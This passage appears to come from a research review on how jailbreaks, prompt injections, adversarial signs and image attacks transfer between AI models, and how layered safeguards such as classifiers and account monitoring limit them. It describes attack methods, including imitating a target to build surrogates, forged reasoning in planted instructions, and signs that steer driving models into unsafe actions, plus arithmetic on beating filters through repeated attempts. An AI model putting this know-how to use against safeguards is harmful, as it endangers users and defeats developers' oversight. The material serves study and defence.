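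Similar models might share jailbreaks only because their developers used similar safety data. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more alike. They collected a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, without ever sending it a harmful request, and trained a student model from another family to imitate those answers. They also included the student's own refusals in the training data so that it would continue to refuse harmful requests.

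With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Afterwards, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs, and so did suffixes optimised on the student. The suffix result is the more direct evidence about optimised text. The experiment resembles the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed, but it used open models as the teachers.

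The experiment supports a causal role for similarity, though transfer did not rise in step with similarity during training. The set of jailbreaks that counted as strong on the student could also have changed during training. For instance, if the student became harder to jailbreak, only the most potent jailbreaks would remain in the comparison, and these would be more likely to work on any target. Training the student on a third model's answers and testing its jailbreaks on the same target would show how much of the gain depends on imitating the target specifically.

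An attacker who did this would need tens of thousands of answers from the target, so the attack would not be zero-query. But a provider looking for forbidden requests would have little reason to notice the queries, because they would all be harmless.

Models can also be similar because they share an ancestor. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models fine-tuned from Llama2-7b-chat. A simple classifier used the original model's internal representation of a jailbreak to predict whether the jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that the classifier had not seen. It was right about 75% of the time or more when it used layers from roughly the fifteenth onwards. The significance of this accuracy depends on what share of the jailbreaks transferred, since always predicting the more common outcome could also score well. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuned versions of a published model keep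 some weaknesses that an outsider can study in the original.

### Whether the two explanations compete

Ball and colleagues explain what happens inside a model when a suffix works, while Angell and colleagues explain which pairs of models share jailbreaks. The two accounts could describe successive parts of one process. If two models represent text in similar ways, a suffix that moves a request away from refusal in one will probably do so in the other. Similar representations would then help text attacks transfer, much as aligned gradients do for image attacks.

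Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, which better safety training may not fix. They measured the similarity between models' representations on harmless prompts so that refusal would not affect it. The refusal-direction explanation instead places the fault in how a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which a developer might be able to change through training.

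Both seem to matter, judging by the models that Meade and colleagues built from Llama2-7B. These models had the same base as Llama2-7B-Chat and so probably represented ordinary text in similar ways, yet they were far easier to jailbreak. Safety training can apparently change how strong an attack a model withstands without changing its general representations much. This fits the similarity results, because two models can rank jailbreaks in the same order even if one of them resists nearly all of them.

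Researchers could test the combined account by measuring the push that the same suffixes produce in many pairs of models. If similarity matters because it preserves the push, it should add little to predictions of success once the push on the target is known. If similarity still predicts success, similar models must share some weakness that the refusal direction does not capture. Such a weakness is possible, since Ball and colleagues' three quantities explain only 19% of the variation on Llama 3.2.

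## Readable instructions, printed signs and image attacks

An optimised suffix usually looks like nonsense to a person, but an attacker can also use a plain sentence, such as an instruction in an email that an AI assistant will process or a command on a roadside sign. Readable attacks like these rely on a meaning that a person would also understand, while unreadable ones, such as suffixes, pixel noise and most adversarial patches, rely on patterns that only a model responds to.

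A researcher can test whether an attack relies only on its meaning by rewording it, translating it or changing its typeface while keeping the meaning the same. If it relies only on meaning, it should still work after any of these changes.

Readable attacks may transfer better than unreadable ones, though each step of the argument for this is open to doubt. Developers train every capable language model to understand language, so the models all interpret an instruction in much the same way. They also train models to follow instructions, so a model that understands a planted instruction may act on it, but it can also understand the instruction without following it. An unreadable pattern may exploit details that only one model has learned, although unreadable attacks on image classifiers often transfer well.

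### Planted instructions on 15 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the model a task, such as sorting emails or fixing code, and let the participant write part of the material the model would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded if the model took a particular harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Over about 272,000 attempts, the success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

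These rates do not measure transfer, because participants could attack each model directly. The same applies to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports success rates near 100% across diverse models in an earlier contest. To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on the 13 models and on two others:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
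|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (source model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant model worked on each of the others about half the time or more. This is close to the best one could expect, since an attack that works once on a model does not always work on it again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least 50% of the time.

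Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation for the pattern could be that each attack has a single strength and works on every model whose threshold is lower. An attack that beats the most resistant model would then beat all the others, even if it exploits nothing deeper. The choice of scenarios may also contribute, because participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest, and any model may be easy to mislead in those 13.

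The table may also overstate what an attacker could achieve without access to the target, because participants could adapt a successful attack on one model until it worked on another. Gemini 3 Pro is a cleaner test because it was not in the contest, so participants could not adapt their attacks to it there. The full set of attacks succeeded on it 16% of the time. Even this test favored the attacker, because participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

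The contest supports the idea that a readable attack can be reused widely. One participant submitted 63 almost identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But capable models differ in how readily they follow instructions from outsiders, even if they all understand them. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus could very likely understand them. Across the models, scores on a test of difficult science questions had a weak negative correlation with vulnerability that was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability.

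Some of the attacks relied on format as well as meaning, imitating the way a model receives messages or writes out its reasoning. Attacks with forged reasoning had the highest success rate in the contest, but transferred slightly less often than attacks with forged messages or formatting (27% compared with about 30%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that they transferred less often because different models expect reasoning in different formats.

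### Signs tuned for a driving model

A driving VLM can't ignore text in the scene, because it has to read real road signs. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a false sign could make such a model choose an unsafe action. The tests used DriveLM, which shows a model six camera images, asks it questions about the scene, and then asks what the car should do. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, answered the questions. Both were general-purpose models that the researchers had not trained further for driving.

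If $g(I_i;\pi)$ is image $I_i$ with the sign added, $p$ the prompt and $t_i$ the action the attacker wants, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[f_t(p,\,g(I_i;\pi))=t_i\big]$$

where $\pi$ stands for the sign's words and colours. The sum counts the images on which the target $f_t$ chooses the wanted action. The attacker needs the target's answers but not its gradients. A language model proposes short phrases, the attacker tries them on the target, and a second search looks for the best combination of phrase and colours.

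Burbano and colleagues also printed signs for a small robotic car with another vehicle stopped in front of it. The table shows how often each model chose the action the attacker wanted:

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, images used for tuning | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
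| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Burbano and colleagues tuned a separate sign for each model and tested it on that model, so the 81.8% is the success rate of a query attack on its own target. They report high "transferability", but they use the word to mean success on new images, as in the second row. An obvious next experiment would be to test each of the two signs on the other model.

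The signs' effect differed between the two models by more than the success rates did, because InternVL often chose the action the attacker wanted even without a sign. The signs raised the rate of that action by 76 to 88 percentage points on GPT-4o and by 18 to 37 points on InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better text recognition. If they are right, a model that reads text better is easier to attack with a sign unless its developer also trains it to ignore such commands. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot confirm their explanation.

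There is some evidence that the meaning of the signs mattered. Burbano and colleagues show examples in which signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also misled DriveLM. In the robotic car test, GPT-4o's output mentioned that the car might crash if it moved forward, but still recommended doing so because of the sign.

A sign's appearance also mattered. In one example, the same word failed in one set of colours and succeeded in another. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, plain signs succeeded 66.2% of the time on GPT-4o and fully tuned ones 84.2%. The difference was larger when a drone had to choose a roof to land on (25.5% and 72.8%). These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of colour, because the researchers tried plain signs with every phrase on the attacker's list but tuned signs only with the best phrase. Still, an attacker who can't query the target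 would have to do without any gain from tuning, or hope that colours tuned on a surrogate also work on the target.

The rates for the robotic car come from photographs taken with its camera in different positions and lighting. They include the effects of printing and the camera, but they are based on the model's commands, not on collisions. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the sign instead of replacing it with a harmless one of the same size. Tests with a simulated drone give some evidence at the system level. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

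### False answers written into traffic scenes

In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing transfer because they do not tune their text on the target. They give a language model a question about a traffic scene and the correct answer, have it write a wrong answer, and place that wrong answer in the image, for example on a vehicle or a building. The attacker has to guess the driving system's question, but needs neither a surrogate's gradients nor queries to the target.

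They report that this text misled several VLMs, including LLaVA, Qwen-VL and VILA. They also compared it with pixel noise built on two surrogates, CLIP and ALBEF, with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Lower values mean more damage:

| Attack | Exact match with the correct answer | Correct according to an automatic judge | Similarity to the correct answer (BLEURT) | Similarity to the correct answer (BERTScore) |
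|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise built on CLIP | 36.7% | 31.3% | 0.446 | 0.677 |
| Noise built on ALBEF | 34.9% | 31.4% | 0.444 | 0.675 |
| Text in the image | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0.556 | 0.733 |

The text did much more damage by the first two measures and less by the two similarity scores, probably because a wrong answer can closely resemble the right one. An answer with the wrong number of pedestrians may differ from the correct answer by a single word, yet it could be dangerous, so the first two measures are more relevant to driving.

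The comparison favours readable text, but it includes no figures for unaltered images, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers the noise caused. Chung and colleagues also built the noise on one surrogate at a time, and noise built on several might have transferred better.

### Images that jailbreak only the model they were built on

The strongest evidence that unreadable attacks can fail to transfer comes from images optimised as jailbreaks. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs. They used the surrogate's gradients to find an image that made harmful answers to many different requests more likely. Zou and colleagues used the same kind of objective for suffixes, but optimised tokens instead of pixels. The images had no perturbation budget, so every pixel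 could take any value.

Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images to jailbreak a single vision-language model (VLM). The attack always succeeded on that model within about 500 optimization steps, whether or not its language model had undergone safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other VLM, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images optimized on eight VLMs at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as an attack on one model, but jailbroke none of the models outside the group.

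They next looked for conditions in which transfer should be easier. These VLMs have a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network between them, called the connector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The researchers compared VLMs whose three parts all started from the same weights. Another language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were, and gave the attacked model about 87.5%:

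| How the target's training differed | Score without the attack | Score with the transferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Additional datasets | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| A first stage that trained only the connector | no transfer | no transfer |

Images transferred better when they were built on more models that closely resembled the target. An image built on eight such models was almost as effective on most targets as a direct attack, but it still failed on the model whose connector had a separate first stage of training. An attacker might find eight close matches for a lightly retrained open model, but there may be none for a closed model that a company built from scratch.

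Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may leave the attacker too much freedom. A 20-token suffix has at most about $10^{100}$ possible values, while one of their images has roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$, so the search can easily find an image that works on eight particular models but on no others. This cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers often transfer even though they also have enormous freedom. With a budget of 16, each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image can take up to 33 values, which allows about $10^{229{,}000}$ different images.

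The attacker's goal may also affect how well an attack transfers. An image jailbreak has to make the model produce a coherent harmful answer, so it is more like a targeted attack, and targeted attacks transfer poorly between classifiers too.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that a more sophisticated search might find transferable image jailbreaks. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Rando and colleagues independently failed to transfer image jailbreaks in the same year.

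### Shared inputs and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proposes an explanation for these failures. Attacks on an input that all models receive can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal activations, or representations, generally transfer only if the models have similar representations.

Suppose a network computes its output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ activations and $w$ a list of weights. A second network can rotate the activations and adjust its weights to compensate, so that it gives the same output for every input. If the attacker changes the first network's activations in the most damaging direction, the share of the effect that carries over to the second is

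$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta$$

where $Q$ is the rotation and $\theta$ the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 activations this is 0.012, so only about 1% of the effect remains, and half the time it helps the target instead of harming it.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the researchers also trained ten image classifiers that had the same design and differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the pixels transferred well between them, but attacks on the activations mostly failed to transfer. The exception was the first layer, where attacks sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that layer.

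For language models, the researchers compared suffixes with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the model in place of words. Soft prompts rarely worked on independently developed models, even those with activations of the same size, but they transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model, saved at different points during further training on three datasets. The activations of these versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models. However, the search for soft prompts was unreliable even on the attacked model, which weakens this part of the evidence.

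The most direct comparison uses 16 VLMs from Prismatic, the main family on which Schaeffer and colleagues had found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks. The researchers optimised text suffixes on two VLMs at a time and tested them on the other 14, without any image. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on models with the same language model as the two surrogates. The vision encoder made little difference. These suffixes were optimised strings, not plain instructions, so an attack does not have to be readable to transfer.

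It is less clear why images should count as attacks on representations, since every VLM receives pixels as input, just as it receives text. The paper argues that, for the language model, an image acts as a change to its activations, and each VLM's connector produces a different change. When the researchers measured 100 ordinary photographs just after the connector, no two VLMs represented them similarly. They also optimised an attack directly on the activations at that point, bypassing the encoder and connector, and it transferred to other VLMs. This test helps locate the obstacle to transfer, but an ordinary attacker could not use the method because they can supply only the image.

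This account is consistent with the failure to transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues saw when a target's connector had its own stage of training. It is also compatible with the transfer of readable signs, even though they reach the language model through the same encoder and connector as an image jailbreak. Developers train VLMs to read text in images, so different connectors must pass on much the same words, but no such training makes them process optimised noise in the same way.

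The experiments cover only VLMs that join a separate vision encoder to a language model. Rando and colleagues tested Chameleon, which processes images and text together from the start, so a mismatch between connectors cannot explain their result. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* suggests that the Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but did not test this. It also cites evidence that models' representations become more alike as models grow. If that continues, image attacks could transfer more widely.

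### Why some driving patches appear to transfer

This account does not easily explain the patches that Fernandez and colleagues built for three driving VLMs. The patches were optimised patterns, not readable signs, yet a patch built for one model often led to unsafe recommendations from the other two as well.

Image jailbreaks failed to transfer between Schaeffer and colleagues' VLMs, even though the models often had the same vision encoder. This suggests that a shared encoder would not be enough to explain why the driving patches transfer. If they transfer because of similar representations, the three driving models probably also have to resemble one another after the connector. Nobody appears to have measured that resemblance for these models.

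Causing unsafe driving answers with a patch is also easier than jailbreaking a model with an image, because a model that chose at random among a few driving actions would already give many unsafe answers. A patch that made the model choose at random would not require the surrogate and target models to have similar representations. Without results for a neutral patch, it is uncertain how much of the effect, if any, was transfer.

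Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing each driving VLM the optimised patch, a neutral patch and a readable sign in the same place. They would record the recommended action and the activations after the connector. If the optimised patch beat the neutral one only on models whose activations changed in similar ways, that would support the explanation based on representations.

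## What a deployed language-model service adds to the model

Most of the jailbreak experiments described so far sent an attack to a model and counted the answers that complied. On a commercial service, the system prompt, filters and account monitoring can still stop an attack that transfers to the model. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI points out that they measure only one layer of protection.

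### What each layer takes from an outside attack

On a deployed service, the model also reads a system prompt that the attacker has never seen. An attacker who optimises a suffix on a surrogate chooses each token for its effect in a particular context, so the surrogate's gradients may be a poor guide when the system prompt changes that context. An attack written in plain language probably loses less of its effect, because its meaning depends less on the exact text around it. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of its test attacks in which a user tried to override the system prompt.

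A company can also update the model without announcing it, so the target may have changed since the attacker chose a surrogate. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI retests its safeguards on jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and runs a round-the-clock programme to deal with new ones. A published attack is therefore likely to become less effective over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) points out that developers cannot patch open-weight models in this way, because they no longer host the weights.

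A suffix optimised only to make a model comply is not optimised to get past the service's input and output filters, which are often classifiers. If the input classifier misses the suffix, the output classifier can still recognise a plainly harmful answer as the model writes it, whatever attack produced the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) state in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their output classifier counters many known jailbreaks, including suffixes found with the 2023 search method.

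Attackers don't have white-box access to a classifier if its weights are kept secret. When OpenAI published the weights of some safety classifiers, David Krueger, a professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that this would make it easier to develop ways around them and similar safeguards. An attacker can test attacks on a published classifier as often as they like without the service's operator noticing.

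A company that monitors accounts can examine many attempts together. An attacker who built several attacks on a surrogate doesn't know which will work on the target, and each failed attempt gives the company evidence. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers higher risk and looks for misuse across their conversations. Companies can also limit the number of attempts or ban the user.

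### How the layers combine

Suppose a transferred attack works on the model alone 20% of the time, 10% of those inputs pass the input filter, and 20% of the resulting answers pass the output filter. If the layers fail independently, the probability that one attempt succeeds is

$$p=0.20\times0.10\times0.20=0.004$$

or 0.4%. The success rate on the model alone would overstate the success rate on the service by a factor of 50. But the attacker can try again, and the probability of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is

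$$P=1-(1-p)^K$$

The chance that at least one attempt gets past the filters is about 4% for 10 attempts, 33% for 100 and 87% for 500. Filters that stop almost every attempt therefore offer limited protection against someone who can keep trying.

Attempt limits and monitoring help by keeping $K$ small. If the input filter also stops 90% of the attacker's other messages, the two filters together block nearly 92% of attempts, and the company can see every block. If it suspends an account at the third block, the attacker has only about a 1.3% chance of succeeding before then, and would need roughly 150 accounts to bring that chance back to 87%. A harmful project may also require many answers, and at 0.4% per attempt, ten answers would take about 2,500 attempts on average.

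The calculation fails if the layers tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose the developer measures each layer separately and finds the same three rates, but every input that would beat both the model and the output filter also passes the input filter. One attempt then succeeds 4% of the time (20% of 20%), ten times as often as under independence, and the attacker needs only 50 attempts for an 87% chance of at least one success. Classifiers trained on the same examples could well miss the same attacks.

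Attempts can also depend on one another. If one attack in 250 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is still 0.4%, but sending the same attack 500 times is no better than sending it once. But an attacker who finds one that works can use it for every later request until the company blocks it. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which here means strategies that work on most forbidden requests in a subject area.

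### What classifiers have achieved in tests

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a language model generate examples of each and trained an input and an output classifier on them. They then invited people to try to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of the attacks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

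Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers in place:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier let through about a seventh of the successful attacks, and the output classifier let through about a quarter of those. Because the researchers measured the two classifiers together, these figures already include any failures they share. However, the prompts rarely worked even on the model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to participants changing the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so the sample is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle stronger attacks.

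The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, was much more practical. On types of jailbreak that the researchers had kept out of its training data, it reduced the success rate from 86% to below 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. The jailbreak test resembles a transfer attack more closely than the contest does because its attacks were fixed in advance, although the researchers had designed some of them to get around classifiers.

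In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together. To save computation, they then added a less demanding first stage that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations. It passed about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to a separate language model, and the system combined the scores from both.

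They had people attack four systems and counted the serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost relative to the older design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
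| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 queries | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 queries | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 queries | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single case. If the system were as vulnerable as the older design, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models under different bounty terms. The saving in compute is much clearer. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture.

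Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, as one would expect if the probe and a classifier missed fewer of the same attacks. The probe may also be hard for an outsider to imitate, because it depends on the activations of a model that the attacker can't inspect. On about 7,000 stored jailbreak exchanges, the best probe alone let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, though they say their method may underestimate this figure.

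Human attackers could adapt to the responses they received, so these results do not give the success rate of a zero-query attack. They also cover only weapons-related questions. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

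### How much effort a service demands

AISI measures protection by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested. For questions about biological misuse, finding one took 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The expert could reuse a publicly known weakness on the earlier model, while the later one required a new attack. The 40-fold increase in time therefore understates how much harder the later model would have been to jailbreak for an outsider who depends on attacks developed elsewhere.

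This protection is uneven. AISI found that some recent systems still gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that companies often defend biological topics much better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A low success rate on one company's product and one subject may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on a different product or subject.

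Improvements to the model add to the protection from the surrounding layers. In OpenAI's tests with cyber-related jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, they would succeed at least once 59% of the time without the surrounding layers. In its tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

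### Answers that comply without helping

A model can fail to refuse and still give the attacker nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that earlier grading methods greatly overstated the effectiveness of jailbreaks compared with human judgement. The simplest of these methods looks for refusal phrases, such as apologies, and counts any answer without them as a success, including nonsense, answers to a different question and vague generalities.

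StrongREJECT instead has a language model decide whether an answer is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the two ratings, the score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest ratings for specificity and convincingness. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625.

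*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared grading methods on eight attacks, three open models and 50 forbidden requests. It used another model, Qwen3-30B, to apply the StrongREJECT criteria, and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. An attack that translates requests into less widely used languages had a 96.0% success rate when graded by checking for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under the StrongREJECT criteria. For Vicuna, one of the three open models, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English.

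The results for optimised suffixes also depended heavily on the grader:

| Model | Refusal phrases, no attack | Refusal phrases, suffix | StrongREJECT criteria, no attack | StrongREJECT criteria, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 34% | 0% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% | 90% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 74% | 0% | 28% |

On Vicuna, the suffix appears to add 60 percentage points when success is judged by refusal phrases, but only 10 points (five requests out of 50) under the stricter criteria. The stricter grader may make mistakes, since Nguyen and colleagues did not validate it against independent human labels. It gave a higher success rate than refusal phrases did for one attack on Vicuna based on persuasive wording, at 100% compared with 92%.

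Differences in how researchers count success can inflate transfer figures more than they inflate success on the surrogate. The attacker optimises the suffix until the surrogate starts to comply, but on another model the same string may only cause confusion, so that the model neither refuses nor gives a useful answer. Suppose the surrogate fails to refuse 80% of requests and gives useful answers to 60%, while the target fails to refuse 40% and gives useful answers to 5%. The transfer rate, calculated as the target's success rate divided by the surrogate's, is 0.50 when counting missing refusals and 0.08 when counting useful answers.

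Grading errors matter more when an attack gets many attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of useless answers, independently each time, it will accept at least one of 100 such answers about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and sampled 100 answers. Every request had at least one success when answers were graded by checking for refusal phrases, but only 50% did under the StrongREJECT criteria, and one of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. Some of the apparent effect of an attack with many attempts may therefore come from the number of attempts, so a fair comparison gives the plain request the same number.

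Better graders can also overstate success. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with a list of points that an unrestricted model's answer would contain. They concluded that many high-scoring answers had gained points through length and were much less helpful than the unrestricted model's. A jailbreak can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, written in the form required by two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A person without the relevant expertise might not be able to tell which answers were wrong.

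## Defences that reduce transfer

A developer can make transferred attacks less successful by training the model to resist any small change to its input, by making it differ from the surrogates an attacker is likely to use, or by cleaning or checking each input before the model acts on it. These defences differ in how much they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and in how well they protect against an attacker who knows about them.

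### Resisting every small change

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it and adjusts the weights to reduce the damage:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause, so a change found on a surrogate cannot cause a higher one. A model that kept this loss low on every input would withstand all transferred attacks within the budget. In practice, developers only approximate the maximum with a few gradient steps, and the trained model still makes many errors.

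In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this training helps against transferred attacks. They used 24 public models as surrogates and 11 attack methods, and assumed that the attacker knows which of the 264 combinations works best. On ImageNet, the attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 80.4% to zero. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design was 36.2% accurate under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs was only 63.0%.

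Adversarial training still works when the attacker knows about it, because it is designed for an attacker who can see the model's weights. But knowing about it helps the attacker choose a surrogate, since robust models are often the best surrogates for robust targets.

### Training against likely surrogates

If attackers can use only certain surrogates, a developer may be able to defend against those more easily. Tramèr and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, ensemble adversarial training, in 2018. The developer computes adversarial examples on other, already trained models and trains the new model on them. A model that trains only on one-step attacks against itself can learn to weaken those attacks but still be fooled by attacks from other models.

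DVERGE (2020) and TRS (2021) train several models together so that an attack that fools one is less likely to fool the others, and then combine their answers. This diversity training is meant to make the models differ from one another, but they may not differ from the attacker's surrogate.

Sitawarin and colleagues' defence, PubDef, is closer to ensemble adversarial training. It trains one model on ordinary images and on attacks computed from public models:

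$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\sum_i\pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x'_i),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x'_i$ is the image altered by the $i$-th combination of public model and attack method, and $\pi_i$ is that combination's weight. The altered images do not depend on the weights being trained. Nothing in the objective therefore rewards resistance to an attack computed on the defended model itself, and someone who obtained its weights could probably still fool it.

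The argument for this objective comes from game theory. The attacker picks a public model and an attack method, and the developer picks a model to deploy. Suppose the developer has trained one model against each possible attack. If $R_{ij}$ is the accuracy of model $j$ under attack $i$, and the developer deploys model $j$ with probability $p_j$, the best accuracy the developer can guarantee is

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{i}\;\sum_j p_j R_{ij}$$

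Suppose model A has 90% accuracy against attacks from one public surrogate and 50% against attacks from another, while model B has the reverse. A developer who always deploys A is guaranteed only 50%, because the attacker will choose the second surrogate. Choosing between A and B at random for each input guarantees an average of 70%.

For PGD attacks from four public models, Sitawarin and colleagues calculated that choosing randomly between specialised models guarantees an accuracy of 73.0%. A single model trained on all four attacks achieved between 90.4% and 96.3%. Random choice often selects a model specialised for a different attack, whereas a single model can learn to handle all four.

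There is no known efficient way to compute the best strategies for both sides when the developer can choose any weights, so PubDef is motivated by the game but does not solve it. Sitawarin and colleagues found that picking one attack at random at each training step usually worked as well as anything else they tried.

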